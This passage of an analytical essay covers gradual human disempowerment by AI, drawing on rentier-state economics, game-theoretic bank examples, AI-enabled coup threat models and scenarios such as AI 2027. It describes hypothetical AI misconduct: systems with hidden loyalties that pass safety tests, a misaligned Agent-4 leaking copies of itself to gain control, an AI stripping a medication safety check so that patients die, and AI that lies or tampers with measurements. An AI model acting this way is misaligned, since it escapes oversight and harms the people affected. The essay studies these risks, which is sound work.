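Here α is capital's share of income, 1 − α is labour's share, and ε describes how strongly the amount of taxable work responds to tax. If ε is 1, the maximum falls from 37.5 percent of GDP when labour's share is 60 percent to about 17 percent when labour's share is 20 percent. The maximum approaches zero as labour's share does.

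The example also assumes that the government can collect the tax on capital. Irwin and colleagues note that multinational technology companies can move profits to low-tax countries. If that halved the effective tax rate on capital, revenue in the doubled economy would be 28 instead of 44, barely more than at the start, and wages would still provide 43 percent of it. Irwin and colleagues worry that governments could run short of money as automation spreads. The last column of the table shows a different danger, a rich government with less reason to listen to its citizens. A country might face the shortage first and become rich later.

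Governments could also rely more on taxing consumption, which Irwin and colleagues favour for as long as people remain the main consumers. A government that relied on sales taxes would lose revenue if households had nothing to spend, so it would keep a financial reason to care about them. However, it could make up the lost revenue by taxing sales to AI-run companies instead.

### States that live on oil

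Rentier states are the closest existing comparison. They get most of their income from a resource such as oil, so they need their citizens' taxes much less than other states do. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people who pay little tax take less part in politics, and that the government can use the oil money to keep the army and the elite loyal.

Drago and Laine made a similar argument that April in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), though not entirely independently, since Duvenaud had reviewed drafts. The title refers to the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in natural resources to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with more varied economies. Drago and Laine expect governments and companies that earn their money from AI to lose their reason to invest in people. Parents might still want human teachers, for example, but nobody with money would gain by funding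 the schools.

*The Intelligence Curse* argues that AI could weaken people's influence more than oil does. An oil state still needs people to run its wells, offices and army, and it has to plan for when the oil runs out. AI could do those jobs and keep improving. The paper suggests watching where governments get their money as a warning sign. Corporate taxes provided 11.5 percent of the average OECD government's revenue in 2022, whereas oil provides about 30 percent of Norway's and 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's. In the last column of the table, tax on capital provides 73 percent of revenue.

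The two works differ on who gains. In an earlier essay with the same title, Drago quotes Laine's view that AI would make those who already have power more effective and harder to displace. On this view, the winners would be human, at least for a while. Kulveit and colleagues think even the rich and powerful could lose control.

Norway is an objection to the comparison because it remains one of the world's strongest democracies despite its oil wealth, which it has put into a fund worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. *The Intelligence Curse* points out that Norway had a stable democracy and an honest civil service before it found oil. It cites a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil but that those already fairly democratic avoided the damage. This is encouraging for established democracies. But Norway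 still gets most of its revenue from sources other than oil, and Norwegians still staff its army and courts, so its success shows only that a democracy can survive when the state relies less on taxing its citizens.

Dictatorships also vary widely. From 1995 to 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and each had been under a single ruler since the 1970s. Oman expanded its public services rapidly, and child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained extremely poor. Irwin and colleagues list Oman among states where most citizens live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

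*The Intelligence Curse* quotes the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who attribute the difference to the threats each ruler faced. In their account, rulers who fear a revolt spend money on the public. Drago and Laine reply that a ruler can always return to repression, and that surveillance and armed drones may make revolts much easier to defeat. If so, AI threatens what helped people in Oman, their ruler's fear of revolt, more directly than what helped people in Norway.

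Oil differs from AI in other ways. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) describes oil as the easiest industry to tax, and one that governments often end up owning because it needs so much money upfront. The leading American AI companies are private, and a government that depended on them might have to do what they wanted. Oil states also sell to foreigners, most of whom need wages to buy fuel. If AI replaced workers everywhere, somebody else would have to buy what it produced. Drago and Laine suggest that companies, governments and very rich people could trade among themselves. This seems possible, but no rentier state has had to rely on such trade.

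### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues apply similar reasoning to culture, by which they mean beliefs and habits as well as art. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an idea that destroyed its followers usually disappeared with them. This limit weakens if AI can create, choose and pass on ideas. An early example is "Sydney", the volatile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. News stories and social media posts about Sydney became training data for later models, and a few lines of prompting could make even another company's model behave like it. Sydney did little harm, and it spread partly because machines could reproduce it easily. Kulveit and colleagues compare relative disempowerment in culture to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art is flourishing while they have little influence over the countries they live in. They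 also expect many people to turn to AI for friendship, romance and advice, because it can offer unlimited patience. The cultural argument is harder to test than the others because people's culture shapes what they want. If someone came to prefer an AI companion, it would be hard to tell whether they had lost influence or changed their mind.

### Which steps need a slow takeoff

Kulveit and colleagues argue that even incremental AI progress could disempower people. They don't compare a slow takeoff with a fast one, so their paper doesn't directly show that slow progress raises the risk. The mechanisms they describe depend on speed in different ways.

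Several of the ways people could lose influence require only AI that is cheaper and better than people. An insurer would replace its assessors whether the AI had improved over ten years or ten months. A government could automate much of its police force through contracts with a single company, even if the rest of the economy had barely changed. Faster progress would make some of these problems worse, because legislators would have less time to regulate AI and the public less time to learn what to distrust.

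A government can rely on taxes from AI only once AI earns a large part of national income, which requires wide diffusion. But that diffusion could also be fast. If AI spread through most firms in three years, government revenue would shift as much as in the worked example, only sooner.

Anticipatory disinvestment needs more time, because a shortage of accountants develops over several years as students choose other degrees and older accountants retire. Such a shortage would hardly matter in an 18-month takeoff. Wages also have to rise for a while before anyone feels reassured by them.

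Political influence probably takes the longest to lose. South Korea and Taiwan took two generations to become democracies after their governments began investing in people, so established democracies may also take more than a few years to decay once they no longer need workers. In a fast takeoff, people might lose their economic importance while their votes, courts and constitutions still worked much as before. In a slow takeoff, governments have time to get used to ignoring their citizens, though citizens can also object over several elections.

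## 2025 and 2026: whether anyone could stop the process partway

Citizens who object to losing influence need someone who can act on their objection. Scott Alexander had expected that nobody could steer a slow takeoff from any single place. Gradual disempowerment consists of thousands of decisions by banks, ministries, hospitals and households, and reversing any one of them changes very little. Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a response to their paper, describes all the known options as horrible.

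### Why one bank can't hold out

Suppose two banks, A and B, are deciding whether people or AI should control their lending. If both keep people in charge, each earns 3. If only one delegates to AI, it earns 4 and the other earns 1. If both delegate, each earns 2, because neither has an advantage and neither fully understands its own loans. The table gives Bank A's earnings first.

| | Bank B keeps people in charge | Bank B delegates |
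|---|---|---|
| Bank A keeps people in charge | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Bank A delegates | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Whatever Bank B does, Bank A earns more by delegating, 4 instead of 3 if Bank B keeps people in charge and 2 instead of 1 if Bank B delegates too. The same is true of Bank B, so both delegate and earn 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would earn if neither did. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If Bank A alone put people back in charge, its earnings would fall from 2 to 1 and Bank B's would double to 4, so Bank A's directors might refuse a campaigner who asked them to do it, even if they agreed with everything she said. The banks can get back to 3 each only if someone gets both to change at the same time.

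The numbers are invented, and real banks might both gain from delegating. The loss would then fall on people outside the game, such as borrowers who can no longer find anyone to explain why they were refused a loan, and neither bank would have a reason to stop.

The banks have better prospects if they meet the same choice every year. Each could keep people in charge for as long as the other does, and delegate permanently if the other cheats. A bank that cheats earns 4 until the other notices and 2 a year after that. If δ is how much a bank values next year's earnings relative to this year's, and it takes k years to notice cheating, the agreement holds when

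δ^k ≥ 1/2

If the banks notice within a year, each only has to value next year at least half as much as this one, but if they take five years, each has to value every year at least 87 percent as much as the one before. Gradual delegation could easily go unnoticed for five years, because a bank can keep its loan officers and have them approve whatever the software recommends.

No amount of patience helps if the cheating bank can ruin its rival first, because it then earns 4 every year. One of the paper's authors described a similar case in the comments under the paper. Two teams of people and AI compete, and whichever has more power at the end of the week survives. One team asks its AI for as much power as possible, while the other adds the condition that people stay in charge. The author predicted that the first team would survive but that its people would no longer be in power.

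A critic asked why both teams couldn't survive, and offered a different version in which two companies are racing and either could be up to three months ahead. One of them spends a month trying to make its AI trustworthy, which works half the time. Its chance of winning falls from a half to a third, and its chance of winning with trustworthy AI is a sixth. That is a large loss, but the company takes it only once, because trustworthy AI could then compete as hard as the rival's.

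The critic thought they disagreed mainly about whether keeping people in control sets a company back once or repeatedly. A company that loses a tenth of its size once stays at 90 percent of its rival's size, while one that falls another tenth behind every year is at about 35 percent after ten years. Building an honest AI system might be a one-time setback, but having people check its decisions is a recurring one.

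Holding out may also become more expensive as others delegate. *Why we might freely relinquish our autonomy to AI* describes a study in which the price of making one's own decisions rose exponentially as more people followed AI advice. Those who followed the advice also had an economic incentive to ban everyone else from deciding for themselves. In the banks' game, the equivalent would be Bank B lobbying for a law against human loan officers.

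### The cost of going back

Suppose a city puts AI in control of its water network. In the first year, the old operators still work for the city and the valves still have handles, so returning to manual control would cost £2 million. Operators then retire, and the city builds pumping stations without manual controls, so the cost rises by 50 percent a year. Returning to manual control would prevent £1.5 million of harm at first, and this figure grows by 30 percent a year.

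| Year | Harm that going back would prevent | Cost of going back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | £1.5 million | £2.0 million |
| 5 | £4.3 million | £10.1 million |
| 10 | £15.9 million | £76.9 million |

An official who compares the two figures every year will correctly conclude each time that going back isn't worthwhile. If the growth rates were swapped, going back would be worthwhile from the fourth year. Whether people can correct a gradual handover late therefore depends a lot on whether the harm grows faster than the dependence.

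The city could keep the cost down by paying a few operators to run the network by hand one weekend a month, but this would look like a waste of money until the city needed them. Ngo (2026), in *Economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy*, argues that this problem is common because a society's gains from efficiency are much easier to measure than its autonomy, by which he means roughly the ability to carry on when others turn hostile. He gives the example of American manufacturing, where moving factories abroad brought economic benefits but left even most US military supply chains dependent on production in China, the country's main rival. He writes that economists usually ask whether one more step is worthwhile, whereas political power depends on what would happen in the worst case.

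Stopping the process can become more expensive without becoming impossible. A city that was being poisoned would find £77 million. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) similarly distinguishes extensive delegation from permanent disempowerment, because people who delegate extensively may still have the right to decide, something to replace the AI with, and institutions able to change the arrangement. Anyone who claims that disempowerment would be permanent has to explain how people would lose all three.

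### Repairs that move the problem

People whose influence over one institution is weakening would probably ask another institution to help. If AI takes most jobs, for example, the government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues accept that this would help households but warn that it would also make them depend on the government. A government that mainly distributes money from AI companies needs its citizens less than they need it, and it can threaten to stop paying them.

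Kulveit and colleagues call this a shifted burden. The economy now serves people only as long as the state does, and the state has its own reasons to stop. Other fixes have similar drawbacks. Regulators could restrict AI-made propaganda, but that would give officials more power over what citizens hear. Giving voters more direct control over the government would also make it more exposed to whatever AI had persuaded them to believe.

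One author later compared conversations about gradual disempowerment to a shell game. People tell him that the state will redistribute the money. When he explains why the state might stop responding to citizens, they say that democratic culture will prevent it, and when he raises problems with culture, they suggest an economic or political remedy. Each answer is reasonable, but a falling need for people weakens all of these safeguards at once.

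Problems in one institution can also spread to others. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to influence both laws and attitudes to smoking, and AI companies could use their profits to win looser rules and earn still more. The tobacco example is partly encouraging, because many countries did eventually restrict smoking. But that took a long time, and governments may find AI harder to restrict if they rely on AI companies to run their own departments, as they didn't with tobacco companies.

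Tom Davidson, whose model of takeoff speeds appeared earlier, has a proposal meant to avoid shifting the burden. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (Davidson, 2025), he suggests that the state use taxes on AI to give everyone a one-time sum of money. People would have to invest it and could spend only the returns, so they would have an income without depending on a government payment every year. A fund the size of Norway's, which holds more than $300,000 per person, would pay each person about $12,000 a year at a 4 percent return.

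This would make people less dependent on annual budgets, but they would still depend on the courts to protect their investments. Davidson asked why property rights would matter more than they do today, when everyone already relies on them. One of the paper's authors replied that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, whereas a pensioner who loses his pension may starve. In a world without wages, nearly everyone would be in the pensioner's position.

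### A line that everyone can see

When a danger has a clear threshold, such as the first atomic bomb, people who want to stop it know when to act and know that others will act at the same time. A ministry that gradually hands its work to AI may never reach such a threshold. If AI decides 30 percent of benefit claims this year and 40 percent next year, nobody can identify the point at which it began deciding too many.

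People can sometimes set a limit where none exists. Ngo argues that a population needs recognisable limits that everyone can defend together, such as strong property rights. Defending such a limit can look irrational in any single case. He doubts that a cost-benefit analysis could have justified Britain's war to recover the Falkland Islands, but thinks others are less likely to seize a country's territory if they know it is willing to fight to get it back.

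A law that allows only a person to refuse a benefit claim could be a limit of this kind. The ministry would have to obey it even when the software was plainly right and the official was slow. The law could also become meaningless without anyone breaking it. If an official signed 400 refusals an hour, with nine seconds for each, the software would in effect be making the decisions.

### Waiting for the problems to appear

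A threshold helps only if people recognise it before they cross it. Davidson points out that by the time the danger of an AI takeover or an AI-assisted coup is obvious, it may already be too late, and powerful opponents will be trying to make it happen. He thinks gradual disempowerment is less urgent because people will see it develop, understand it much better than they do now, and have powerful AI to help them respond. Everyone would also have an enormous incentive to stop it if it threatened to leave them all powerless. This suggests leaving most of the work on it until later.

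Cotton-Barratt and Ord had a similar hope for slow takeoffs in general. That hope would fail in a case like the city's water network, where officials understand the problem better each year but going back also becomes less worthwhile. Davidson is probably right that much research can wait until people know more about the problem, but the decision to keep the operators has to come sooner, because otherwise they will be gone by the time the research is finished.

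Kulveit and his colleagues would also ask who will respond. According to the author who described the shell game, the institutions that build superintelligent AI will already be full of weaker AI, which will have changed the institutions' goals and how much they need people. A government that had relied on AI advice for ten years would have to use that advice to decide whether it relied on AI too much.

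Davidson is also optimistic because gradual disempowerment without a takeover seems to require AI that is somewhat misaligned but not trying to seize power, and he doubts that this would last. Companies could ask millions of AI systems, thinking more than 100 times as fast as people, to work on alignment for years. If the systems made progress, their successors would be better aligned. If they sabotaged the work, people would face an ordinary takeover threat. Carl Shulman made much the same argument in 2019.

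Davidson also gives a possible answer. Alignment might get harder as AI becomes more capable and its work more complicated, so that even millions of researchers never solve it. Companies might also stop paying for the research if customers were happy with AI that flattered them. Nobody knows how hard alignment will be for systems that don't exist yet, so this argument can't settle the matter.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect people to stay in control for a different reason. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the world without becoming like a separate species. They mean "normal" as a description of AI today, a prediction about the foreseeable future, and advice about how to treat it.

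*AI as Normal Technology* bases part of its argument on how inventions spread. In slides with the same title, Narayanan distinguishes a new capability, the products that use it, early adoption, and the later stage when people adapt what they do. Language models are a capability, an AI code editor is a product, and individuals making simple apps with AI are early adopters. He sees a big gap between models and products, and warns that testing a model doesn't show whether a product is useful.

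Slow diffusion is also a premise of gradual disempowerment, so the disagreement is mostly about what happens to people's jobs as AI spreads. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes Narayanan and Kapoor as expecting control to remain mainly with people and organisations, and a growing share of people's work to be controlling AI. They reject the idea that superintelligent AI would make human labour superfluous.

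If they are right, people will keep most of what Kulveit and colleagues fear they will lose. A worker who supervises AI still earns a wage, pays tax and can go on strike. But someone has to be willing to pay for the supervision. Firms will do so voluntarily where it prevents expensive mistakes. Where it mostly slows them down, a firm that pays for it is in the same position as the bank that kept its loan officers. A law could require every bank to employ supervisors, but such a rule would work better within one country's banking system than between rival armies.

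The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, suspects that the essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. She may be right about its readers, but that doesn't affect whether its prediction is correct.

### Asking the AI for advice

In 2021, Christiano argued that an aligned AI chief executive would warn its board about a coming disaster. Critics made a broader version of this argument in the comments under *Gradual Disempowerment*. One wrote that if developers can cheaply make AI do what its users want, people will ask it what would happen under different kinds of government and avoid those that would leave them powerless. Shareholders and officials would do this out of self-interest. Each person could also have an AI representative that earned and bargained on their behalf as well as any other AI could.

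One of the paper's authors called this a good objection, and said that much would depend on how hard it was for people to cooperate. They might be fine if it were easy, but if it were hard, they might fall into the trap knowingly. A warning doesn't change the payoffs in the banks' game, because both banks already know they would be better off if neither delegated. It helps only if the AI can also arrange an agreement that both banks trust.

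Another author expected AI to serve the companies and governments that build and deploy most of it, as institutions, rather than the individuals inside them. In his imagined example, a user asks such a system how to avoid losing influence. The system replies that the government needs massive reform but that it can't advise on destabilising the government, and offers to help with the user's mental health instead.

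In his view, even presidents and chief executives mostly serve the organisations they seem to lead. A chief executive who refused to pursue growth might soon lose the job. In the comments on Davidson's notes, he gave the example of the British tax authority, which is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs even though the king now has little say in what it collects or how the government spends the money. AI-run organisations might likewise carry the names of people who have little say in them.

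A commenter objected that British kings hadn't lost power gently. Charles I was beheaded during a civil war, a later revolution overthrew James II, and the kings who gave up power peacefully had seen what happened to those who refused. The comparison therefore fits a violent takeover in some countries and a peaceful surrender in others better than it fits gradual disempowerment. It does support the author's smaller point that someone can keep a title long after losing the power that came with it.

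Honest advice may also be useless to someone who asks the wrong question. Another commenter gave the example of American rules that stopped people from getting tested for Covid early in the pandemic. An AI would have told any official who asked that banning testing was a terrible idea, but nobody needed to ask that. Junior officials wanted to know the standard procedure, and senior officials wanted to know which decision was least likely to embarrass them. An AI could have answered these questions truthfully and the testing would still have stopped.

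This seems the best reply to the critics because it doesn't require the AI to be misaligned in any ordinary sense, but it is weaker when the danger is extreme. Officials who would let AI help them avoid embarrassment would probably react differently if they learned from it that they were about to lose their jobs, savings and perhaps their lives.

Some of the disagreement is about the word "aligned". The author who gave the tax authority example thought gradual disempowerment could happen with AI that did what its developer wanted and approved of, and resolved conflicts between those wants tolerably well. Davidson replied that if AI were that good, he would worry about gradual disempowerment much less than about AI that seeks power.

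Davidson also rejects the assumption that handing decisions to AI is bad. People can be selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and aligned AI could be better in all these respects. Keeping people in charge might be like letting a ten-year-old make the important decisions. He thinks refusing to hand over control to aligned AI could be a grave mistake, and that handing it over could give people more effective control over what happens to them.

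Davidson is right that a family isn't disempowered when it hires a good lawyer and hands over some decisions to get more of what it wants, but the family can dismiss the lawyer. If nobody can replace the AI or even judge its work, people will get what they want only as long as the AI stays aligned, and they will have no remedy if it turns out to be misaligned.

### Whether a few people would stay in charge

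Davidson finds it hard to believe that the rich and powerful would lose control too, unless the AI is misaligned. He argues that when people no longer earn wages, income will go to the people who own capital. Even if AI systems earned wages, competition between copies might push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, and governments could tax the wages at more than 50 percent. He expects wealth to become very concentrated, but among humans.

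He makes the same argument about politics. A few countries and companies lead in AI, and he estimates that dozens of people control them. These people would have truthful AI to forecast what was coming, and since they would deal with each other repeatedly, they could keep an agreement as the patient banks do. He guesses that a catastrophe in which everybody loses power even though alignment is solved is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

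If a few dozen people keep control and eight billion lose it, nearly everyone has still been disempowered. Davidson agrees that this could happen gradually, without a coup, if the elite simply let markets and politics take their course. He finds this version of the argument much more convincing than the original. This kind of disempowerment would also need different remedies, such as wider ownership of AI companies. One of the paper's authors pointed out in 2025 that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI.

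The critic who had defended AI advisers thought the elite could at least afford to keep everyone else alive, since feeding the world costs only about 1 percent of its output. Another commenter replied that food is a low standard, and that maintaining today's living standards would take nearly all of today's output. Both can be right. If the economy grew a hundredfold, today's living standards would cost about 1 percent of output. The difficult period would be earlier, when the economy had grown perhaps threefold and those living standards still cost a third of output.

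Another author doubted that the elite would protect even themselves. A leader might accept being rich and powerful for a hundred years and letting AI do as it pleased afterwards. Each leader who took this deal would gain an advantage now, which would put pressure on the others to take it too. Leaders who wanted to cooperate would also have to agree on how to divide the gains, and there may be no obviously fair way to do that.

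A more sympathetic commenter named three conditions that would keep people in control. AI must not lie egregiously or tamper with measurements, powerful societies must not give AI strong property rights before they know it is aligned, and there must be no world war. The commenter put perhaps a 20 percent chance on capable AI secretly working against people, and a 10 percent chance on it lying egregiously even if it wasn't, so the first condition would have about a 28 percent chance of failing. The commenter agreed that if people lost one of these protections, the feedback Kulveit and colleagues describe would make it hard to recover.

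Davidson then tried to write the strongest case against his own view. He imagined about 20 leading AI companies, hundreds of firms adapting their models, and several rival blocs of countries. In this scenario, the AI doesn't seek power, but it gives its owners only a little of what they want and directs more than 99 percent of the resources to worthless aims of its own. People still use it, because those who refuse fall behind. Many prefer AI that plays down the problem, and they treat warnings as insults. Countries can't use AI to check that rivals are keeping their promises, because nobody trusts it.

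He found this more convincing than he had expected, though he still thought a change that large was unlikely. The main difference from his optimistic version is how many people must agree. If each party independently had a 95 percent chance of keeping an agreement, all of them would keep it 77 percent of the time with five parties, but less than 1 percent of the time with a hundred. Real agreements can survive a few cheats, so the actual difference would be somewhat smaller.

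Whether people could stop the process partway affects whether a widely spread takeoff makes gradual disempowerment more likely, and not just a larger share of the total risk. Davidson's best reason for thinking that they could is that only a few actors will hold power. That reason weakens as capable AI spreads, and so does Shulman's point about a handful of governments. But this argument concerns the number of competitors, and a slow takeoff with five competitors would be easier to manage than a fast one with fifty.

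### Whether people would fight back

Jedlička objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment leave out resistance, and expects two opposing groups to form. "AI-loyalists" would include AI companies, their employees and others who depend on them for a living. Their opponents would be people for whom AI had mainly meant losing work or independence. Institutions would also respond differently from place to place. The European Union's welfare systems might absorb job losses better than America's, and the Chinese Communist Party could control both AI deployment and public debate more tightly.

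His main proposal is that a "social singularity" could come before the technological one. This is the point at which people's reactions to the AI they expect become strong enough to redirect its development. A prediction that AI will take over could then turn out false because people believed it and acted to stop the takeover.

As evidence that people resist, he cites the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. More recent examples include hunger strikes against AI development, attempts to sabotage models by corrupting their training data, and the 2023 strike by American screenwriters. He thinks today's displaced workers may organise more effectively than the Luddites because many are highly skilled.

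The evidence supports part of Jedlička's argument. People have often fought back, so a slide into disempowerment without serious opposition would be historically strange. But Jedlička concedes that the machine-breaking had little lasting effect, and the machines spread anyway. He also allows that a failed revolt can strengthen those in power and delay change for decades. A frightened government might respond to riots by automating its police faster. Disempowerment would then be less smooth than Kulveit and colleagues describe, but it could still happen.

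Differences between countries could make the process easier or harder to stop. If one country kept human officials while its neighbours automated, the neighbours would have a working example to copy and experienced people to learn from. But that country would be in the same position as the bank that kept its loan officers, and its voters might grow tired of being poorer. How long it could hold out would depend on how much poorer it was and whether its neighbours threatened it.

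Timing may be the most serious problem for Jedlička's argument. A strike works while employers still need the strikers. At the accounting firm described earlier, the accountants could have won almost any concession while AI was raising their pay, but they had little to complain about. By the time most of them were out of work, the firm could ignore their complaints.

Jedlička's idea of a social singularity offers a way round this, because people can organise against what they expect before it happens. A slow takeoff gives them more time to organise while they still have some bargaining power. The screenwriters, for example, went on strike partly over AI when the studios still couldn't make a television series without them.

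## 2025 and 2026: whether a fast takeoff avoids the problem or replaces it

A fast takeoff would give people much less time to organise than the screenwriters had. It might also be over before anyone depended much on AI. In that case, gradual disempowerment would hardly have begun, because firms would still need accountants and governments would still need taxpayers when the strongest systems arrived. Whether people would be better off than after a slow takeoff would depend on who or what ended up controlling those systems.

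### Capability can outrun adoption

AI progress can be too fast for institutions even without a sudden jump. In January 2023, Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* explained his forecast of a three-year takeoff, in which AI goes from being able to do 20 percent of the world's cognitive work to being able to do all of it. He counted a task as one AI could do only if a firm could profitably hand it to AI with less than a year of preparation. Even without a jump, he saw a 15 percent chance that the takeoff would last less than one year and a 60 percent chance of less than five.

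He guessed that AI able to do all cognitive work would need 10,000 times as much effective computing power (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) as AI able to do a fifth of it. But he also thought that the amount used in the largest training runs would probably grow more than fivefold a year during a takeoff, and could grow a hundredfold. A 10,000-fold increase would take just under six years at the first rate and two years at the second. Investors would have good reason to fund this growth, because AI that could do a fifth of cognitive work could add about $10 trillion a year to world output, while the world was then spending about $20 billion a year on AI software research. AI would also do more and more of that research itself.

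A student who began a three-year accounting degree at the start of such a takeoff would graduate when AI could do every job, including accounting, though she would never have seen a sudden jump in its abilities.

Davidson still saw a 40 percent chance that takeoff would last more than five years, because AI might learn the easiest fifth of tasks long before the rest. He also thought AI that could do everything was unlikely by 2030. Progress since then makes that forecast look too cautious. By his reasoning, the easier such AI is to build, the shorter the takeoff will be.

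He expected adoption to take longer. He thought, without much confidence, that aligned AI would take about ten years to go from doing 20 percent of economic tasks in practice to doing more than 95 percent. If both periods began on the same day and adoption rose at a constant rate, AI would be doing a little over 40 percent of the work when it became able to do all of it. He expected laboratories, however, to use AI in their own research almost as soon as it was good enough, so the most complete handover might happen inside the companies that build it.

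Capability growth and diffusion can each be fast or slow, which makes four combinations. Two appear in *The future of AI*, five scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank. A third appears in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a detailed story about a fictional American company called OpenBrain. The fourth is Critch's flash economy.

| | AI spreads slowly | AI spreads quickly |
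|---|---|---|
| **Capability grows gradually** | CFG's "Plateau": AI stays useful but narrow, and firms take years to adopt it | CFG's "Big AI": capable agents that still need supervision change whole industries within a few years |
| **Capability jumps** | *AI 2027* in late 2027: the strongest systems stay inside one company | Flash economy: automated traders have agreements with almost every major company in five months |

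Gradual disempowerment requires AI to spread, so it is more likely in the right-hand column. But a small group can still control widely used AI. In "Big AI", people rely on AI agents owned by a few firms for most of daily life. In one of the scenario's two endings, even governments can't challenge those firms.

### If a misaligned system takes over

Suppose a misaligned system gains a decisive strategic advantage before AI has spread far, perhaps because its developer had the kind of lead that worried Kokotajlo in 2019. Banks still employ loan officers, and human soldiers still staff the army. The system doesn't need them to hand over their work, because it can defeat or bypass them. People lose their jobs, savings and votes because of the takeover, rather than losing their influence because nobody needs their work.

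Davidson gave about a 15 percent chance that AI would become able to disempower humanity while it was still adding less than $3 trillion a year to a world economy of about $100 trillion, roughly the value of automating 6 percent of cognitive tasks. He thought AI would be able to do more than 60 percent of such tasks, and probably more than 85 percent, before it could overpower humanity, so this outcome requires a very large gap between what AI can do and what people use it for.

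His other 85 percent covers worlds where AI is already adding more than $3 trillion. But that is only 3 percent of world output, and a society could pass that point and still be far from depending on AI. In either case, a takeover this early prevents gradual disempowerment only by bringing about a similar result sooner.

### If a few people take over

Anyone who wants to seize a country today needs soldiers, officials and engineers to go along with it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways AI could remove this obstacle:

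- A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI that is loyal to one person.
- The leaders of an AI company could build secret loyalties into systems that other people then buy, such as military robots that pass every safety test.
- A few insiders could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to plan, persuade and hack.

In *AI 2027*, several executives and officials fantasise about doing this. The company's rules for its AI imply a chain of command with the company's leaders at the top. Nobody acts, partly because the plotters worry that their allies will lose their nerve or that the AI will betray them. The company has also just switched to AI whose reasoning people can read, which makes a secret loyalty harder to hide. The committee in charge then lets every member see the others' conversations with the AI, so that nobody can use it to plot against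 a colleague, though this gives the public less protection from the committee itself.

A coup of this kind removes the protection people get from soldiers' ability to refuse orders. It doesn't require competition between banks or the slow automation of ministries, and it can happen while most people still have jobs. Some humans would remain in control, but nearly everyone else would meet Kulveit and colleagues' definition of disempowerment.

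The plotters might not stay in control for long either. A commenter on *AI-Enabled Coups* argued that plotters would make it very easy for a misaligned AI to take power for itself, because they would have to trust it with the coup and couldn't easily have other people check it. The commenter added that if the AI did hand the country to the plotters, that would be a sign that alignment was working.

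The paper recommends that AI projects share their strongest systems with several parties, and that governments buy AI for critical uses from more than one supplier. Both measures make a coup harder by spreading capable AI, but they also add to the competition that drives gradual disempowerment. The conflict is limited, since a government can use five suppliers rather than fifty. Still, someone who mainly fears a coup should want AI more widely shared than someone who mainly fears gradual disempowerment.

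### If several systems share the lead

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) retells *AI 2027* with three American companies only a month apart. They need customers and investors, so they sell strong systems early. A hospital network asks one of these systems to update the software in its medication dispensers. The AI removes a safety check that rarely matters to make the software faster, although it knows this could cause overdoses, and four intensive care patients die.

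In November 2027, Agent-4, a misaligned system that the United States has shut down, arranges for copies of itself to leak onto the internet. It contacts the leaders of several dozen countries and offers to help them keep up with the Americans. More than a dozen governments cautiously start using it for minor tasks. It also helps hackers and terrorists, so governments want more of its help fighting crime. Within about a month, many of them have put it in charge of aiming drones and missiles.

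This resembles the handover that Kulveit and colleagues describe, since each government gives up control for fear of falling behind the others. But a month is too short for students to give up on accounting, or for a state to switch from taxing wages to taxing AI. People would still have much of the bargaining power they lose in a slower handover.

In the scenario, the leading countries sign a treaty that shuts down about 90 percent of the world's AI computing power for several months. The economy suffers badly but survives, partly because outside customers had been using only 13 percent of the original total. If the remaining 10 percent all went to those customers, it could cover about three-quarters of what they used before. Had they been using 60 percent, it could have covered only a sixth. A fast takeoff may therefore leave people still able to shut down most AI without the economy collapsing.

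More companies would also produce a greater variety of AI. If each company independently had a 30 percent chance of building an aligned system, three companies would have a 66 percent chance of building at least one aligned system, but also a 97 percent chance of building at least one misaligned system. The AI Futures Project scenario leaves open whether the aligned systems would usually win, but in this story they negotiate. Agent-4 and a Chinese ally estimate that they have only a 10 percent chance of a successful takeover, so they agree to leave Earth alone in return for three-quarters of the resources in space.

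Kokotajlo commented that these events seemed a bit too fast and optimistic, but he takes them seriously because similar things often happen in his group's tabletop exercises. The hospital episode may be more useful, because the deaths make the public and Congress take AI seriously before the worst systems appear. Selling AI early therefore increases people's dependence on it but also gives them a warning.

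### If one authority limits the competition

In the earlier example of two banks, each earned 1 more by letting AI control its lending, whatever the other did. A regulator could reverse this incentive with any fine larger than 1. If the fine were 2, a bank that delegated alone would earn 2, less than the 3 it could earn by keeping people in charge. If both delegated, each would earn nothing, and either could earn 1 by putting people back in charge. Both banks would therefore keep their loan officers and never pay the fine.

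A national regulator can't do this for rival armies or foreign companies, but a fast takeoff might create an authority with no serious rivals that could. In the more hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, the American government in effect shuts down the projects of OpenBrain's five closest domestic competitors and sells most of their computers to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 percent. A committee of 10 to 20 executives and officials, including the president, oversees the company. Researchers build AI that seems aligned, and an American-led world government eventually follows.

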